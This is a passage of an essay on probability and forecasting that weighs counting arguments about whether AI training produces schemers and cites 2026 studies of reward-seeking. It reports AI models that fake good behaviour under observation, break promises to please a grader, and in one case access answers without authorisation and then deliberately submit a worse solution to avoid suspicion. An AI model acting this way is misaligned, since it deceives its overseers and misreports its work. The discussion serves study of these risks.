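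The Wrights could make progress on one part of the problem at a time. They measured the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel and practised steering with gliders before they added an engine. If a flying machine depended on 100 yes-or-no design choices and only one set of answers worked, a builder who could test each choice separately would find the design in 100 tests. If the machine gave no sign of improvement until every choice was right, a builder who tried a million designs a second would need about 40 quadrillion years to try them all.

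Effort therefore has to come with feedback. People had wanted to fly for centuries. The American scientist Samuel Langley had government money, but his full-size machine crashed twice in the weeks before the Wrights succeeded. The share of workable designs was equally small for all of them, but the Wrights had better ways to tell which changes brought them closer to flight. Whether a society would aim at a good future at all is a separate question.

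The chess program Stockfish can be almost certain to win even though its moves are hard to predict. To see how, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a player has 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns, and that three of the 30 always keep a win within reach whatever the opponent does. Someone who moves at random has a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of choosing a good move every time, so winning play has a smallness of about 133 bits. A player who recognises the three good moves wins every game, but she can do so in 3⁴⁰ ways, or about 12 billion billion. A spectator who doesn't know which good moves she prefers has almost no chance of predicting the whole game.

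Small lapses add up, though. If a strong player finds a good move 99 percent of the time and one bad move loses the game, she wins about 67 percent of games in which she has to make 40 moves. Her opponent may also be just as good at steering towards the opposite result, so her chance of winning depends on the difference in their skill. A forecaster who considered each player's effort separately would predict that both of them will win.

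### Carlsmith's counting arguments

A counting argument is an inference from "more of the possibilities have this property" to "the outcome will probably have it". Carlsmith accepts that the simplest version, in which good goals are rare and so an AI will probably have a bad one, ignores the power of training. The version he examines starts after training has taken effect, so it concerns only AI models that score well.

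Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer could score well because it wants the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Those are all fairly specific goals. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. It would collect the coins because a good score now helps it gain power later. The possible models that score well therefore include many more schemers than non-schemers. On what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer.

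Carlsmith doesn't rely on this argument, because he doesn't see how to justify the final step. That step would follow if training were equally likely to produce each individual model, but training may favour one whole class over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob will eat when we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. If the area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, counting restaurants gives Chinese food an 83 percent chance, and counting cuisines gives it 33 percent. Carlsmith is tempted to move towards the second figure, but he thinks the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because with more to choose from, Bob is more likely to find an unusually good one.

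Joe Carlsmith bases his view on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There are many ways a model could become a schemer and still score well, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training won't produce one. A model that tries to score well so that the laboratory's staff will get raises is also possible, but it needs one peculiar goal, and he wouldn't give it significant weight merely because nobody had ruled it out.

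Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" but says it is the one that moves him. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through the usual kinds of training on varied, long tasks. He thinks several pressures make scheming less likely. A schemer has to work out how good behaviour serves its long-term plan and watch for chances to escape, and this extra effort could lower its score. Before a model understands that it is in training, it would also pursue an unwanted goal openly, and training would penalise it whenever this reduced its reward.

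### Networks that learned to add

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply to Carlsmith with a parody that applies the same reasoning to overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but gives bad answers to new ones. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises must get the new answers right, while one that overfits can get them wrong in any way. By this reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

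Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that other researchers had trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, a number with more than 430 million digits. Many of these assignments agree with all 992 training answers, but the fraction of those that also get more than half of the remaining sums right was too small for their mathematical software to handle. The parody therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

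This target is much smaller than Carlsmith's when measured in bits. If every assignment has equal weight, getting half of the unseen sums right has a smallness of about 614 million bits. The 992 training answers contain only about 14,000 bits, since each picks out one sum from 19,999. Under equal weighting, those bits don't help with new problems, because all 19,999 answers to any unseen sum remain equally common among the assignments that fit the training answers, just as every continuation remained equally likely for the person who counted sequences of As and Bs. The rest of the selection has to come from the network and the training method, which must favour some assignments enormously before any data is used.

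Many researchers shared the parody's expectation of overfitting before the rise of deep learning. They thought a model with more adjustable settings than training examples was doomed to overfit. Belrose and Pope cite *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a popular 2006 textbook, which uses the example of curves drawn through a set of points. Infinitely many sufficiently flexible curves pass through all the points, and almost all of them predict terribly elsewhere. The same reasoning implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions. But experiments found that, with suitably adjusted training, wider networks usually generalise better and never worse.

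Networks can represent functions that fit their training examples but fail on new ones, so an inability to represent bad functions doesn't explain why they generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training "poisoned" networks, which they rewarded both for getting their training examples right and for doing badly on a second set of examples. These networks had nearly perfect training scores, but their accuracy on further examples they had never seen was below 53 percent, where guessing would give 50. In the experiment that Belrose and Pope reproduce, ordinary training on the same kind of task reached 98.5 percent. The poisoned networks also tended to have settings close to those of the network that generalised well, so ordinary training passed near many bad solutions without ending up in one.

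Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible networks does not help predict what training produces. They estimate the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

### Was it wrong to take overfitting seriously?

The experiments refute the strict argument for overfitting about as thoroughly as any experiment could, because that argument implied that the observed result had a probability of practically zero. The hazy version is harder to refute. As Belrose and Pope construct it, a network could overfit in many ways, so overfitting deserves substantial weight. They point to a great deal of evidence that this conclusion is false. But the conclusion was only that overfitting deserved real credence before anyone had tested it, and that seems right. A researcher who had no idea how gradient descent behaves would have been rash to give overfitting a probability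 of 0.1 percent.

Suppose someone gives a 25 percent chance to every possibility that a vague counting argument supports, while a critic gives each one 0.1 percent. The first person expects three out of four of these possibilities to turn out false. If one does, that person gave the result a 75 percent chance and the critic gave it 99.9 percent, so it favors the critic's view over the other by a factor of only about 1.3.

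The critic can fairly answer that overfitting is more relevant to scheming than an unrelated question would be, because scheming, if it arises, will also come from gradient descent. Across many tasks, gradient descent has repeatedly favoured functions that continue the pattern in the data. This should lower a forecaster's credence in scheming by more than the factor of 1.3, though how much more depends on how similar overfitting and scheming are.

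Another reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted a network's possible settings, which gradient descent adjusts, rather than the functions those settings produce. Many different settings can produce the same function. In the comments on the essay, several people argue that simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so a count of settings predicts that networks will generalise.

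Suppose a toy network has 1,000 switches, each either on or off. If one function requires 100 switches to be in particular positions and leaves the other 900 free, 2⁹⁰⁰ settings produce it. If another requires 900 particular positions, only 2¹⁰⁰ settings produce it. Each is a single function, but the first has 2⁸⁰⁰ times as many settings. This difference in the number of settings could also explain the poisoned networks, which can lie close to the good ones and still make up a tiny part of the space. A search would then rarely end at one unless somebody rewarded it for doing so.

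Counting settings is better justified than counting functions, because training starts from random settings and moves through the space of settings. It is still an approximation, since training doesn't pick at random from the settings that score well. Anyone who uses such a count to argue that scheming is likely also has to show that more of these settings correspond to schemers than to non-schemers, and nobody has measured that.

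One commenter asked what the counting contributes once we weight the possibilities. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true bias is close to 0.6. Most of the wrong guesses fit the tosses so badly that their number hardly matters. Another commenter answered that any calculation over a finite list multiplies numbers by weights, and that every reasonable weighting he could construct for neural networks still favoured AI systems that care about something other than what people want. That may be so, but the result then depends mostly on the weights, and a reader who doesn't share them has no reason to accept it.

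The commenters also discussed an older experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to run to the right, and when they moved the coin, it often ran past. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. Astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned to go for the coin. One commenter concluded that "many goals fit the training data" is a poor way to predict what a network learns. Someone replied that the AI in the game was far too simple to scheme, whereas a more capable AI could pursue almost any goal by working out what its trainers wanted and doing it while they were watching, so adding more varied games wouldn't expose it.

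### Lookalikes that pass the same tests

The two sides part over possibilities that lie outside the target but pass every test that the target passes. Call them lookalikes. Suppose that the target has a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the lookalikes together have a share of 2⁻⁹⁰, and everything else fails the tests. Perfect selection removes everything else. If all the survivors have equal weight, the probability of the target is

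2⁻¹⁰⁰ / (2⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2⁻⁹⁰) = 1/1,025

or about one in 1,000. The tests have raised it from about one in 10³⁰ by supplying 90 bits of selection, but the last 10 bits separate the target from the lookalikes, and the tests can't supply those. Repeating the same tests a million times would make no difference.

If training is r times as likely to produce each target possibility as each lookalike, the probability of the target is r/(r + 1,024).

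| r | Probability of the target |
|---|---|
| 1/32 | 0.003% |
| 1 (equal weight) | 0.1% |
| 32 | 3% |
| 1,024 | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 99.9% |

We can use these made-up shares to work out the r that published estimates of scheming require. The target is now all the non-schemers that pass the tests, and the lookalikes are all the schemers. Carlsmith's 25 percent chance of a schemer corresponds to an r of about 3,000, and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent corresponds to about a million. Both estimates require training to favour non-schemers strongly, and the two values of r differ by a factor of 333, or about 8.4 bits. That difference is small next to the 100 bits with which the argument began, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to release an AI system, because a 25 percent chance of a schemer is a serious danger and a 0.1 percent chance is a remote one.

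A new test can help if lookalikes fail it and the target passes. A test that half of the lookalikes fail supplies one bit of evidence. Ten independent tests of this kind would bring the target to even odds, and 17 would bring it above 99 percent. Such tests are easy to find for addition, because a network that has only memorised 992 answers will probably fail on the next problem. A schemer, unlike an overfitted network, will also pass the next test if it recognises it as a test.

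Training can still disfavour a schemer that passes every test, if scheming takes more of the network's capacity or time. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do counts against it substantially more than the very simple goal training could give it counts in its favour. He is also tempted to think that both effects are too small to matter compared with everything else that influences training. These arguments all concern r, but none gives a number for it.

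### What training favoured in 2026

By 2026, researchers could measure how training affects one important kind of lookalike, the reward-seeking model. Such a model does what it predicts its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. More training of the same kind can't remove it, because it already gets the maximum score.

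Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training, from different points in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and receives scores. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

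The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers taught the models these beliefs through documents rather than task instructions, because models sometimes recognise a stated preference as a test and do what the tester seems to want.

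Promise-breaking is a single task, and both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same version had before reading any documents. The researchers suspect that the documents made both copies think more about honesty in general. But the pattern also appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the researchers set the grader's taste in matters such as single or double quotation marks against the taste of users or developers. On average, the models sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, the models' preferences stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

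OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before it was trained to cheat on tests for a higher score, and by 86 points afterwards.

These results are evidence against the assumption that high scores naturally lead a model to do what its developers meant. In the lookalike calculation, they suggest that some kinds of training shift the weight towards reward-seeking as they continue. But they don't support the strict counting argument either. Wanting reward is one specific goal, and Carlsmith classes models with that goal as non-schemers, so the enormous number of goals a schemer might have can't explain why reward-seeking increases. A likelier explanation is that thinking about the grader raises scores on many different tasks.

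The measurement can't show why a model wants the grader's approval. A schemer that wanted to avoid having its goals changed would also do what the grader rewards, for as long as the grader had any power over it. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seekers. They also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its access from the grader, but it could have done this just to protect its score on that one task.

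*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking should spread. On each task, the AI either seeks reward by reasoning about the grader or relies on task-specific skills. Whichever approach scores better becomes more common, and practice improves both. If the AI masters the task-specific skill quickly, reasoning about the grader loses its advantage before it can spread. With many different tasks, what the AI learns about graders on one task can help on the others, while task-specific skills may transfer less well. Reward-seeking can then take over even if it was very rare at the start.

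In this model, a greater variety of tasks can make up for a lower starting probability. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking wins and those where it loses is nearly a straight line, so for each tenfold cut in the starting probability, the number of tasks must be multiplied by about the same factor for reward-seeking to still win. The post warns against taking the details seriously, since the model is built on the assumptions that there are only two kinds of reasoning and that getting better at one doesn't help with the other. A commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour anything useful in many places, including honest competence.

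With growth of this kind, a small starting share matters less. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a habit by 1.01. A habit that begins in one episode in a million reaches even odds after about 1,390 rounds. One that begins in one episode in a billion is a thousand times rarer but takes only about 50% longer, or 2,080 rounds. The direction of the pressure matters far more, since neither habit would ever become common if each round multiplied its odds by 0.99.

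Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes this kind of reasoning testable on real models. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, breaks down the change in how often a model shows a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can treat the cause. If the method holds up for the largest training runs, developers could estimate the direction and strength of selection for a given trait instead of guessing from how many possible models have it.

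In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the growth in reward-seeking that o3 showed. This was one attempt on one model, made during a training course. It doesn't refute the o3 result, but it weakens the case that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. The outcome may depend on how long the training lasts, which tasks it includes or how capable the model is at the start.

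Developers can also train for the traits they want. According to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for truthfulness, openness to correction and similar traits can broadly improve performance on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien got the same result with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, which improved in subjects outside its training and better resisted prompts to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models, which they put down mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

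Training could raise scores on alignment tests by moving probability towards the target, or by teaching models what such tests reward. To separate these explanations, researchers could give models trained in this way the pairs of invented documents that Højmark and colleagues gave to o3, and check whether a model still behaves well when it believes that the grader no longer rewards good behaviour.

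## Which past record applies to an event without precedent?

Researchers can't repeat human extinction or the first appearance of a new technology as they can a training run, so forecasters often rely on history. Most predicted upheavals never happen, so someone who hears a dramatic prediction can start by expecting life to go on much as before, then look for reasons this case might be different.

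Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts that expecting little to change is a reasonable default for most questions. Zucker cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,000 predictions from 284 political experts over several decades. The experts barely beat chance, and they did worse than simple statistical models that extended recent trends. But extending a trend can also predict a large change. An economy that grows 3 percent a year for a century becomes about 19 times as large.

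Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, where about an hour of training improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly a tenth. The training covered looking for comparable past cases, but also other habits, such as averaging several estimates, so we can't attribute the whole gain to base rates.

### How often the answer is yes

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has a long record of yes-or-no questions. Grilo (2023) found in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* that 34 percent of them had resolved "yes". The table compares several ways to forecast such questions by their Brier scores, where lower is better. The scores for "always 0 percent" and "always 34 percent" follow from the share of "yes" resolutions.

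| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0 percent | 0.34 |
| Always 50 percent | 0.25 |
| Past rate of "yes" in the question's categories | 0.247 |
| Always 34 percent | 0.224 |
| Metaculus community, a tenth of the way through a question's life | 0.160 |
| Metaculus community, averaged over a question's life | 0.127 |

A forecaster who was certain that nothing ever happens would have done worse than one who always said 50 percent. Some questions ask whether things will stay as they are, though, so "yes" doesn't always mean a change. The past rate of "yes" answers within a question's categories hardly helped either. One possible reason is that a question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve "yes" early but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline, so the questions already resolved at any moment may include too many yeses.

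The community did much better because its members used information about each case. Its advantage was smaller on questions about AI, where it scored 0.210 over a question's life, compared with 0.248 for the category rate.

Prices on Polymarket, a betting site, have been even more accurate. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket* examines 7,661 markets with data from April 2026, about 2,000 of which had enough price history to compare different dates. The Brier score was 0.042 thirty days before a market resolved and 0.025 one day before. These figures don't show that Polymarket's bettors are better than Metaculus's forecasters, since the site picks events it expects to attract bets, and many may be easy to predict.

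A base rate can also become inaccurate without warning. In a forum comment, Dubrawski quotes a rough count made in July 2020 by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus. Since the start of March, 54 percent of the site's yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes", compared with a historical average of about 30 percent. Forecasting 30 percent on every question would have earned a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 in ordinary times and about 0.31 in those months, which is worse than forecasting 50 percent on every question.

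### Laplace's rule of succession

An event without precedent has no successes in its record, and the record may be short. Dividing successes by trials then gives silly answers. By that method, someone who had seen the sun rise on each of three days, and knew nothing else about it, would be certain that it would rise on the fourth.

Laplace proposed a better rule. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. We can derive his rule with a picture that goes back to Thomas Bayes.

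A red ball rolled along a table is equally likely to stop anywhere, and p is its distance from the left end as a fraction of the table's length. White balls are then rolled in the same way, and each one that stops to the left of the red ball counts as a success. Each white ball has a chance p of success, as Laplace assumed.

After n white balls, there are n + 1 balls on the table, and they divide its length into n + 2 gaps. If s of the white balls were successes, s + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the red ball. The next ball is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, because we roll every ball in the same way and the last one is as likely as any other to be first, second or third from the left, and so on. The probability that it is a success is therefore

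(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no trials, the rule gives one half, the same answer the man in the lottery story gave. After three sunrises in three days, it gives 4/5. After 98 As in a row, it gives 99/100, the same figure Huemer's starting point produced. The rule works as if we had seen one success and one failure before the first trial, and real observations gradually outweigh these two imaginary ones.

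If we list k possible outcomes instead of two, and treat every way of dividing the probability among them as equally likely, the formula becomes

(s + 1) / (n + k)

So the probability again depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose that an outcome has not occurred in 10 comparable cases. Its probability is 8.3 percent if we list two outcomes, 5 percent if we list 10 and 0.9 percent if we list 100. With 1,000 cases, the same three lists give 0.100, 0.099 and 0.091 percent, so a long record nearly removes the difference. With no record, each outcome gets an equal share of the probability.

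The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe five possible futures for AI. It could fizzle out, remain a tool with good or bad results for society, or become something like a new species that either treats humans well or causes their extinction. When there is no past record, Laplace's rule gives each future the same probability, so the two good ones get 40 percent between them. If we merge those two into one, it gets 25 percent. According to Zucker, Metaculus forecasters gave the two good futures 48 percent and extinction 12 percent.

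### Choosing where to start

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

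Davidson noticed that the same rule would have been absurd in 1956. It would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and a 91 percent chance within ten years. (The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which equals 1/11.) The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83 percent with two-year trials and rising to 99 percent with monthly ones.

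Davidson therefore chooses the probability of success on the first trial instead of accepting one half. If he sets it to 1/N and keeps Laplace's one imaginary success, N replaces the 2 in Laplace's formula, and the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it is based on general knowledge about similar projects but not on how close anyone is to AGI.

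He chose N by comparing AGI with several classes of past developments. The class he found most relevant was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. His conservative estimate from this class was a first-year probability of 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance of success within a century. His optimistic estimate was 1/50, which implies about a 50 percent chance within 50 years. Considering all the classes, he favoured a first-year probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100.

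With N = 300 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2 percent. For the first 16 years after 1956, with no failures, it was 1 − 299/315, or 5.1 percent. So 64 years of failure lower the forecast by only 0.9 percentage points, and the forecast is low mainly because of the choice of N.

Davidson's estimate rose to 8 percent when he counted trials by the amount of work researchers had done, and to 15 percent when he counted them by computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

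Davidson describes the arguments from his reference classes as fairly weak. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of his report, calls the framework "useless" because there was never a clear first trial with a sensible probability of success. This seems too harsh. Anyone who says AGI is unlikely soon because nobody has built it yet must decide how much each year of failure counts, and Davidson at least makes that decision explicit.

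A more serious limitation is that the framework leaves out evidence about how fast AI is improving. Zucker reports that a later Metaculus forecast had a median of 2032 for a "general-level AI system". The definitions may differ, but that median implies roughly even odds by 2032, while Davidson's central estimate gave less than 8 percent by then.

### Cowen and Alexander on the unknown

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, uses history to argue against trusting any forecast. He points out that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about human extinction from AI and considers all specific scenarios unlikely. The essay prompted Alexander's reply about bloxors and the alien ship.

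He also suspects that imagining the future from scratch makes people too pessimistic. Destruction is easy to describe, but it is hard to explain how a whole society will hold together after a great change. The longer people think about such a change, the more likely disaster seems to them, even if they learn nothing new.

Cowen expects AI to cause large disruptions. He notes that the printing press also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and may have contributed to Europe's religious wars, but he would still choose to have the press. He supports work on making AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it.

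In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Alexander says people made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they assumed it was a long way off, and then progress was faster than most of them expected.

The accusation has some force, since every specific future can be unlikely even if many of them end in extinction. But Alexander's summary leaves out much of Cowen's case for going ahead. Cowen thinks Americans' long period of calm is ending anyway, so pausing AI wouldn't preserve it. He also wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and doesn't believe countries would cooperate on a pause. Someone could accept all this and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, but they would then need to explain why the benefits justify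 that risk.

Cowen's argument is weaker when he cites fire and printing as leaps that turned out well on balance. This is a claim about a base rate, and his agnosticism about the future doesn't support it. If nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, we need a reason to expect the next one to resemble the last few.

A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* adds that long-term effects can be unpredictable even when immediate effects are predictable. Engineers may be able to tell that a particular reactor design could melt down, even if they have no idea how nuclear power will change society.

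*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that people who disagree about AI often agree about how uncertain the future is but disagree about which of two kinds of engineering AI resembles. Modern airliners rarely crash, and when one does, several things have usually gone wrong at once. A new computer program usually fails the first time it runs, and fixing one bug often reveals another. An engineer who doesn't understand a new program has reason to expect it to fail. One reader objected that the essay never shows why past accidents are a good guide to a catastrophe that kills everyone, which was the main point in dispute.

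### A hundred inventions and a dozen species

Alexander offers two records that suggest opposite answers. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity. But by his count, human-like species have given rise to more intelligent ones about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. He reads these as base rates of about 0 and 100 percent. Writers on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

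Laplace's rule makes both figures less extreme:

inventions: (0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1 percent

species: (12 + 1) / (12 + 2) ≈ 93 percent

The second figure is still almost a hundred times the first. A forecaster who weighted the two classes equally would get 47 percent, and one who gave the species a weight of 10 percent would get about 10 percent. The answer depends almost entirely on the weights, which neither record supplies.

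Both figures also depend on a starting probability of one half. Laplace's rule implies that the first major invention, perhaps the plough, had an even chance of ending humanity. After a hundred harmless inventions, it gives a probability of 1 − 101/201, or just under 50 percent, that at least one of the next hundred will kill everyone. Few people who cite the harmless inventions believe that. If we follow Davidson and start at one in 10,000 instead, the chance that the next invention after those hundred will kill everyone is one in 10,100. If we start at one in 100 for the species, twelve replacements out of twelve raise the probability only to 13/112, or about 12 percent.

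The records have other flaws. Any list of past inventions that we can read will show no human extinctions, because nobody would have survived to compile one that did. Our survival is still some evidence of safety, because it would have been less likely if inventions were very dangerous. The dozen species cases might tell us less than a dozen independent ones would, because the species all belong to one branch of the tree of life, and an older species may sometimes have gradually turned into the newer one or interbred with it.

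### Three rates for one man

Philosophers call the difficulty behind Alexander's example the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may be common in some and rare in others. Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also affects accounts of probability that don't define it as a frequency. Those accounts also have to specify which facts about a case an estimate should depend on.

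Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss a standard example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only 10 of them paid. Ten of the attendees were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99 percent if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10 percent if we treat him as a Boy Scout and 33 percent if we treat him as a Canadian. The obvious class to use, Canadian Boy Scouts, contains only Alfred.

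We can tell from the counts that Alfred paid, although the rate for the whole crowd made that look almost impossible. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only 10 people paid in total. Someone who paid must therefore be in both groups, and Alfred is the only person who could be. If 11 people had paid, the counts would be possible whether or not Alfred had paid, and we would be left with three conflicting rates.

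Forecasting sites have the same problem with their categories. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, calculated the average outcome in each category on Metaculus, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The 5th percentile of these averages was 0 and the 95th was 0.784. A question that fits several categories could therefore have very different base rates, depending on the category chosen.

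### What can favour one class over another

A class is more informative if its members share the causes that matter for the new case. Roth and Tolbert retell a story about the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a private club in Washington where most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The attendants all wore uniforms, as the club required, and Franklin didn't, so his clothing was a better guide than his race to whether he worked there. She should have compared him with other people at the club who weren't in uniform.

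For AI, people dispute the relevant causes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

Two of the guests in effect relied on different past records. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects the risks to be manageable, argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence, pointed to complex software, which has never stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Both records may be accurate, but which is the better comparison depends on whether people will have time to respond after the first serious failure. Yampolskiy thinks they will not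 get a second chance.

A class is also more trustworthy if the forecaster chose it before seeing its base rate. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each case, and a forecaster looks through 20 separate classes of 10 cases each. Each class has a 35 percent chance of containing no such event, so about seven of the 20 will show a base rate of zero. A forecaster who wants to call the event unprecedented can then pick any of those seven.

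Statistical tests can help decide whether a class is too broad. According to a University of Kent blog post, the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 to choose between reference classes with Akaike's information criterion. This formula rates a model better for fitting the data and worse for each extra quantity estimated. Suppose an outcome occurs in half the cases in one group and a quarter of those in another. The formula favours a single shared rate if each group has 8 cases, but separate rates if each has 40, because chance is then a less plausible explanation for the difference.

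The best test of a reference class is whether it predicts cases that weren't used to choose it. Roth and Tolbert show how this kind of test can settle disputes when there are many predictions. Suppose two hospital models agree about most patients, but for one large group the first predicts that 20 percent will return within 12 weeks and the second predicts 40 percent. The hospital can treat that group as a new reference class and count how many return. Whatever the count is, at least one model must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, and the hospital can correct that model. By repeating this process, the hospital can remove any large disagreement that affects many patients.

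The method doesn't work for a single person like Alfred, or for an event that would happen only once. Alexander's two classes imply different outcomes when people build AI more intelligent than themselves, and there is no group of past civilisations in which to count the results. But someone who favours either class can say what it implies about less drastic events that will come first, such as whether people keep control of AI systems that outperform them at particular jobs. The outcomes of those events will be evidence about which class to use, unless both classes imply the same things until the final event.

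## What should doubt about the argument do to the number?

A forecaster can calculate a target share or a base rate correctly and still end up with the wrong probability, because the argument that links the figure to the future may be flawed. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that readers shouldn't adopt that figure even if the report looks watertight, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that look watertight, many would have hidden flaws.

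If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

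We can use the same formula for a small target. Suppose someone counts possibilities and gives the target one chance in a million, and a forecaster is 90 percent confident in that argument. The answer also depends on the fallback, which is the probability the forecaster would give the target if the argument failed.

| Fallback | Probability of the target | Part that comes from the fallback |
|---|---|---|
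| One half | 5% | 99.998% |
| One in a thousand | 0.01% | 99% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 10% |
| One in ten million | 0.00009% | 1% |

In the first two rows, nearly all of the result comes from the fallback. Both results would hardly change if the counting argument had given one in a trillion instead of one in a million. Doubt moves the estimate towards the fallback, which need not be one half. In the last row, it moves the estimate down.

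A little doubt matters much less when the argument gives a moderate figure such as 10 percent, because the extra term is then relatively small. It matters again for figures close to 100 percent. Someone who is 99.9999 percent sure that the future will go badly is giving a good future one chance in a million, so the table applies to that forecast too.

### How often do careful arguments fail?

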